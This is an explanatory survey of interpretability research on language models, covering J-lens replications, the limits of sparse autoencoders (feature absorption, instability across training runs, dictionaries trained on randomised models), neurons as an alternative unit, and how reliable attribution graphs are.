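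Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". His team found that these tokens appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous, for example after a line that might or might not be from a poem. The Claude experiments had not shown this. Steering against the tokens made the model miss more puns and rhymes, but removing them had little effect. This is an early sign that the model represents an operation it is about to perform, but the team used only two hand-picked prompts for each kind of text.

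*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clearer failure. It compares how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the next word the model itself would choose. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More training text and different settings did not reverse this.

The ranking test provides little evidence about the main claims. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens rarely predicts the next word before the last few layers, and they regard this as a sign that it shows intermediate concepts. The author's second test is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens was also worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, even though its averaging over later positions should help with this. However, the models have at most 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.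 The author, a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, also did not try any swaps.

The post also describes a false success. The J-lens beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers after the author kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix. But across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can score well without using any information from the activation.

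Others have reimplemented the method on small open models. *JLence* covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and its Jacobians match the effects of directly making small changes to the activations to within about 2%. Such checks confirm that the Jacobians are calculated correctly, but they do not confirm the interpretation. Repeating the comparison between the J-space part of a concept and the remainder would be more informative, and the experiments Nanda reports for Qwen do not include it.

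## Whether the features researchers extract are the model's own units

Much of the evidence about single prompts, such as the step from Dallas to Texas or the rhyme with "rabbit", comes from features of sparse dictionaries. In experiments, changing these features changes the model's output. But researchers train the dictionary separately from the model, and its features may not be the units the model uses in its computation.

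In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves out nothing the model represents) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into simpler ones). Researchers first hoped that neurons would meet this standard, and later that large enough dictionaries would.

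### What the training objective leaves open

The standard objective for a sparse autoencoder is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j c_j\Big], \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j c_j d_j, \quad c_j \ge 0$$

where $h$ is an activation, $c_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction (usually of length 1), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. One of these, TopK, keeps only the $k$ most active. In either case, the objective contains nothing about how later layers use $h$. A dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few features gets a good score whether or not the model computes with those features.

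In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the true directions in artificial data where those directions are known. They generated 100-dimensional activations by adding up about 20 random directions at a time from a list of 3,200, and trained four designs of autoencoder with exactly the right size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions.

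In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A design can therefore reconstruct well while missing most of the true features.

Results on artificial data depend on how hard the problem is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recovered the true directions almost perfectly in a different artificial test, provided the dictionary had enough features and the penalty was within a certain range. Researchers who study a real model don't know the true directions, so they cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

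### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If a high score showed that a dictionary had found what a model learned, dictionaries for models that have learned nothing should score poorly. Heap and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, an open series with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and compared those autoencoders with ones trained on the intact models.

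The researchers scored features by how well a plain-language description predicts their activity. A language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it. The model then receives texts with marked tokens and judges, from the description alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. Scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and scores fell close to chance.

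The control suggests an explanation. In a randomised network, the vector at "dog" still depends on the word "dog". If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W h = \sum_j c_j\,(W d_j)$$

which is a sum of the same kind with the same activities. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for "dog", and its description will be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about dogs.

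Another measurement did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features, while most features in randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues object to using average description scores as proof, but they do not claim that dictionaries for trained models find only such token-specific features. Their objection applies less to a feature for a planned rhyme or an unstated disease, because no single token in the prompt activates it.

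Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Working mainly with a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they fixed the features' output directions at random values, or fixed the input directions that determine when features respond. In a milder version, the output directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They report these overall comparisons:

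| Test | Fully trained dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is an intervention, such as trying to make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people in Paris speak French. Some causal tests, including this one, cannot distinguish a fully trained dictionary from a partly random one. This may be because the test trains a selection of features for each edit, and a dictionary with 73,728 features offers many combinations.

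The milder restriction is less severe than it sounds, though. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can therefore still turn each feature a long way towards a useful direction. With completely fixed output or input directions, the explained variance dropped to about 0.6, and the editing score was also clearly lower. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries and not as a verdict on the method. They did not test transcoders, the kind of dictionary behind attribution graphs.

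### Features with gaps

The sparsity penalty can also distort features in a predictable way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, which a model needs for spelling tasks. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A different feature, which responded to variants of "short", was active on that word instead.

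The model could still name the first letter of "short" because the "short" feature had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature. The "short" feature's direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S", and it was so strongly active that it added about as much of that information as the general feature normally did. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had deleted the "starts with S" part of its direction.

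Absorption follows from the training objective. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular, and suppose that the activation at "short" is $p + s$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction uses both at strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary that replaces the second feature with the combined direction $(p+s)/\sqrt{2}$ uses only that feature, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly and do equally well on other words that start with S, so the second dictionary has the lower loss, even though its "starts with S" feature is inactive at "short".

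Absorption can happen whenever one property implies another, as being in Dallas implies being in Texas. Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and some for two other small models, and found absorption in all of them. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it, so adding features does not solve the problem. A feature labelled "Texas" could therefore be inactive at some mentions of Texas even though the model represents the state there. This makes an inactive feature much weaker evidence that the model is not representing a property than an active feature is that it is.

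### Size and chance

Chanin and colleagues also found a less harmful effect called splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. For example, one dictionary had one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Leask and colleagues studied how features change with dictionary size by comparing dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved.

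Some of these features contained new information. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary half its size had nothing similar, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other features mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, in narrower categories or new combinations.

Leask and colleagues illustrate these combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent the coloured shapes with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large dictionary can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features because fewer are active at once, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

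To find out whether real features are such combinations, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a feature like the one for Einstein may also contain something the parts don't capture.

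Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers at the start of training. They counted a feature as shared if comparing input directions and comparing output directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Some unshared features still had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated.

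Later estimates vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found unique matches for fewer than 4% of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, a GPT-2 feature reappeared in about 75% of other training runs.

| Study | Model | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Same partner by input and output direction | 30% |
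| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Same partner by input and output direction | 42% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) | Gemma 3 and Llama models | Unique match | 1–4% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | A similar output direction | about 75% |

The matching rule and the design and training of the dictionaries each account for some of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agreed less when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. Dictionaries with a penalty on total activity also agreed more than TopK dictionaries, although TopK had done best at recovering known directions in the artificial test.

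Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries to find out which features reappear across runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features tended to be rarer and to respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their rarity.

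The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same part of the activation space, so the dictionaries had apparently described the same region with different axes. For instance, if two features lie in a plane, another pair of axes in that plane can describe the same activations. A claim about one of the axes might therefore not hold after a new training run, although a claim about the information in the plane would.

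*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as necessary for recovering true features, since dictionaries that disagree cannot all be right. But agreement is not sufficient, because absorption lowers the loss in every run and could well produce the same distorted feature each time.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some disagreement between dictionaries may arise because a concept has no single direction. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues, in which a group of GPT-2 features for weekday names formed a cycle when combined. Suppose that a model places day $k$ on a circle in the plane of two directions $e_1$ and $e_2$:

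$$h_k = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right) e_1 + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right) e_2$$

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a dictionary can capture them with seven features, one for each day. It can also use three features 120 degrees apart, with at most two active for any day. Rotating all three by the same angle still allows perfect reconstruction of every day. A large dictionary would tend to learn the seven features because they need less total activity. A small one might learn the three, at an angle that depends on chance. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues argued on similar grounds in a 2026 study that we should expect dictionaries to differ between runs when concepts have several dimensions.

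If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle and computes with that circle, it could find the day three days after any other by rotating the circle three sevenths of a turn. A graph that treats each day as a separate feature would instead show seven links, such as Monday to Thursday and Tuesday to Friday. Each link would be correct, and interventions on single days would confirm it, but the graph would miss the rotation that produces them all. To distinguish the two accounts, a researcher could move the activation to a point between two days and check whether the output changes as the rotation predicts.

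### The unexplained remainder and simpler tools

Dictionaries also leave part of every activation unexplained. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that published dictionaries for the outputs of middle MLP layers explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. In Leask and colleagues' series of GPT-2 dictionaries, the largest was 128 times the size of the smallest and had a mean squared error of 1.14, compared with 2.72 for the smallest. When they replaced the model's activations with the largest dictionary's reconstruction, predictions worsened 2% as much as when they set the activations to zero. Even 2% may be noticeable, because zeroing a whole layer's residual stream does so much damage. Variance is also a poor guide to importance,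 so the part that a dictionary misses could contain little variance and still have a large effect, like the J-space part of a concept.

Simpler tools often work at least as well as dictionaries. In the first-letter experiments, no dictionary feature matched an ordinary linear probe. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which raw activations worked better than dictionary features, either for steering models with simple methods or for detecting concepts with probes. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt also worked better than steering.

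These comparisons measure how useful a feature is, not whether it is one of the model's own units. Probes have an advantage because they are trained on labelled examples, while dictionaries are trained without labels. A genuine input-side feature can also be bad for steering because it hardly promotes any words. But the results do weaken the argument that dictionary features must be the model's own units because they work so well.

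### Neurons as an alternative

The obvious alternative is to use the units that the architecture already provides. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons are distinct parts of the computation in a way that directions in the residual stream are not. Ye and colleagues asked how much clearer dictionary features really are than polysemantic neurons, and ran the same tests on both. Two of them gave these results:

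| | Concept detection, Gemma 2 2B | Concept detection, Llama 3.1 8B | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Neurons of a randomised model | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The dictionary detects concepts only very slightly better than neurons do, and the difference is much smaller than the variation between concepts. Neurons have lower absorption scores than the dictionary, but so do the neurons of a randomised model, so a low score doesn't show that the units are meaningful. When the researchers inspected features by hand, they found conceptual ones about as easily among neurons as in dictionaries.

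Ye and colleagues compared a transcoder with the MLP layer it imitates and found that most of the transcoder's features had no similar neuron. They suggest that the transcoder may be creating features that the model doesn't have. But a transcoder that separated the several meanings of each neuron would also have features that match no neuron, so the result is ambiguous.

Attribution graphs need units that give small circuits, and neurons were thought to give large ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to earlier comparisons, which used the MLP's output coordinates instead of the neurons' activations. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence then closed the remaining gap in circuit size between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

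The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model should score "does" above "do". The researchers kept a small set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B active and fixed all the others at their average activity. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position, were enough to preserve almost all of the difference between the two verb forms' scores. Fixing those 200 and leaving the others active removed almost all of it.

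A circuit of neurons has a practical advantage because it consists of parts of the model itself and needs no error term. But even a small circuit can be hard to understand, because a neuron that helps choose "does" here can have an unrelated function in other text. A label based on this task might therefore not apply elsewhere.

### How reliable attribution graphs are

Attribution graphs have the same problems as the dictionaries they use, and some of their own. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. This test is demanding because errors from each layer carry into later layers and add up. Adding error nodes makes the replacement match the original on a single prompt, but it doesn't explain why the two differed.

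Graphs also gave their developers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. The other prompts may involve computation that features describe badly, such as the computation that determines where attention heads attend. If so, a theory based on the successful cases would overstate how much of a language model's computation consists of neat steps between nameable concepts.

A graph can also give the right output for the wrong reason, which researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Suppose that a neuron responds only when two properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both present, each with a value of 0 or 1:

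$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

If the two properties always occur together in the transcoder's training text, a feature that computes $y = x_1$ has no error, so training does not favor the correct formula over it. The graph will then show a link from $x_1$ but none from $x_2$, and ordinary text will not reveal the mistake. Removing $x_2$ alone will reveal it, because the real neuron drops to 0 while the graph predicts 1.

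Interventions on the original model supported the graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues have since traced the same kind of question in an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of a trained dictionary. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's output. Because a different group found a similar intermediate step in a different model, using a different kind of unit, a quirk of Anthropic's transcoder is unlikely to explain the result.

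### What can survive a change of dictionary

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations, without assuming that it lists the features a model truly uses. A description of this kind can still make correct predictions. When researchers change several features at once, the model receives

$$h' = h + \sum_j \Delta c_j\, d_j$$

and later layers respond only to the sum. If a second dictionary divides the same change among different features, the effect on the output is identical. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree about every single feature and still agree that a certain direction, or a certain plane, makes the model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

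Claims about groups of features should be more robust than claims about individual ones. The conclusion that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step to answering "Austin" depends on a group of features, and swapping that group had the predicted effect. Claims based on counting features, such as what share were active in all three languages in the antonym experiment, are less robust. A larger dictionary might split a shared "say large" feature into one for each language, which would lower the share even though the model had not changed. The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model has a similar weakness, because it relies on a different dictionary for each model.

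Repeating an analysis with dictionaries of several sizes and from several training runs would show which conclusions depend on the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction error, and notes that combining several runs makes results more robust but takes more computing time. The extra time could be considerable for a dictionary with 30 million features, like the one used for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
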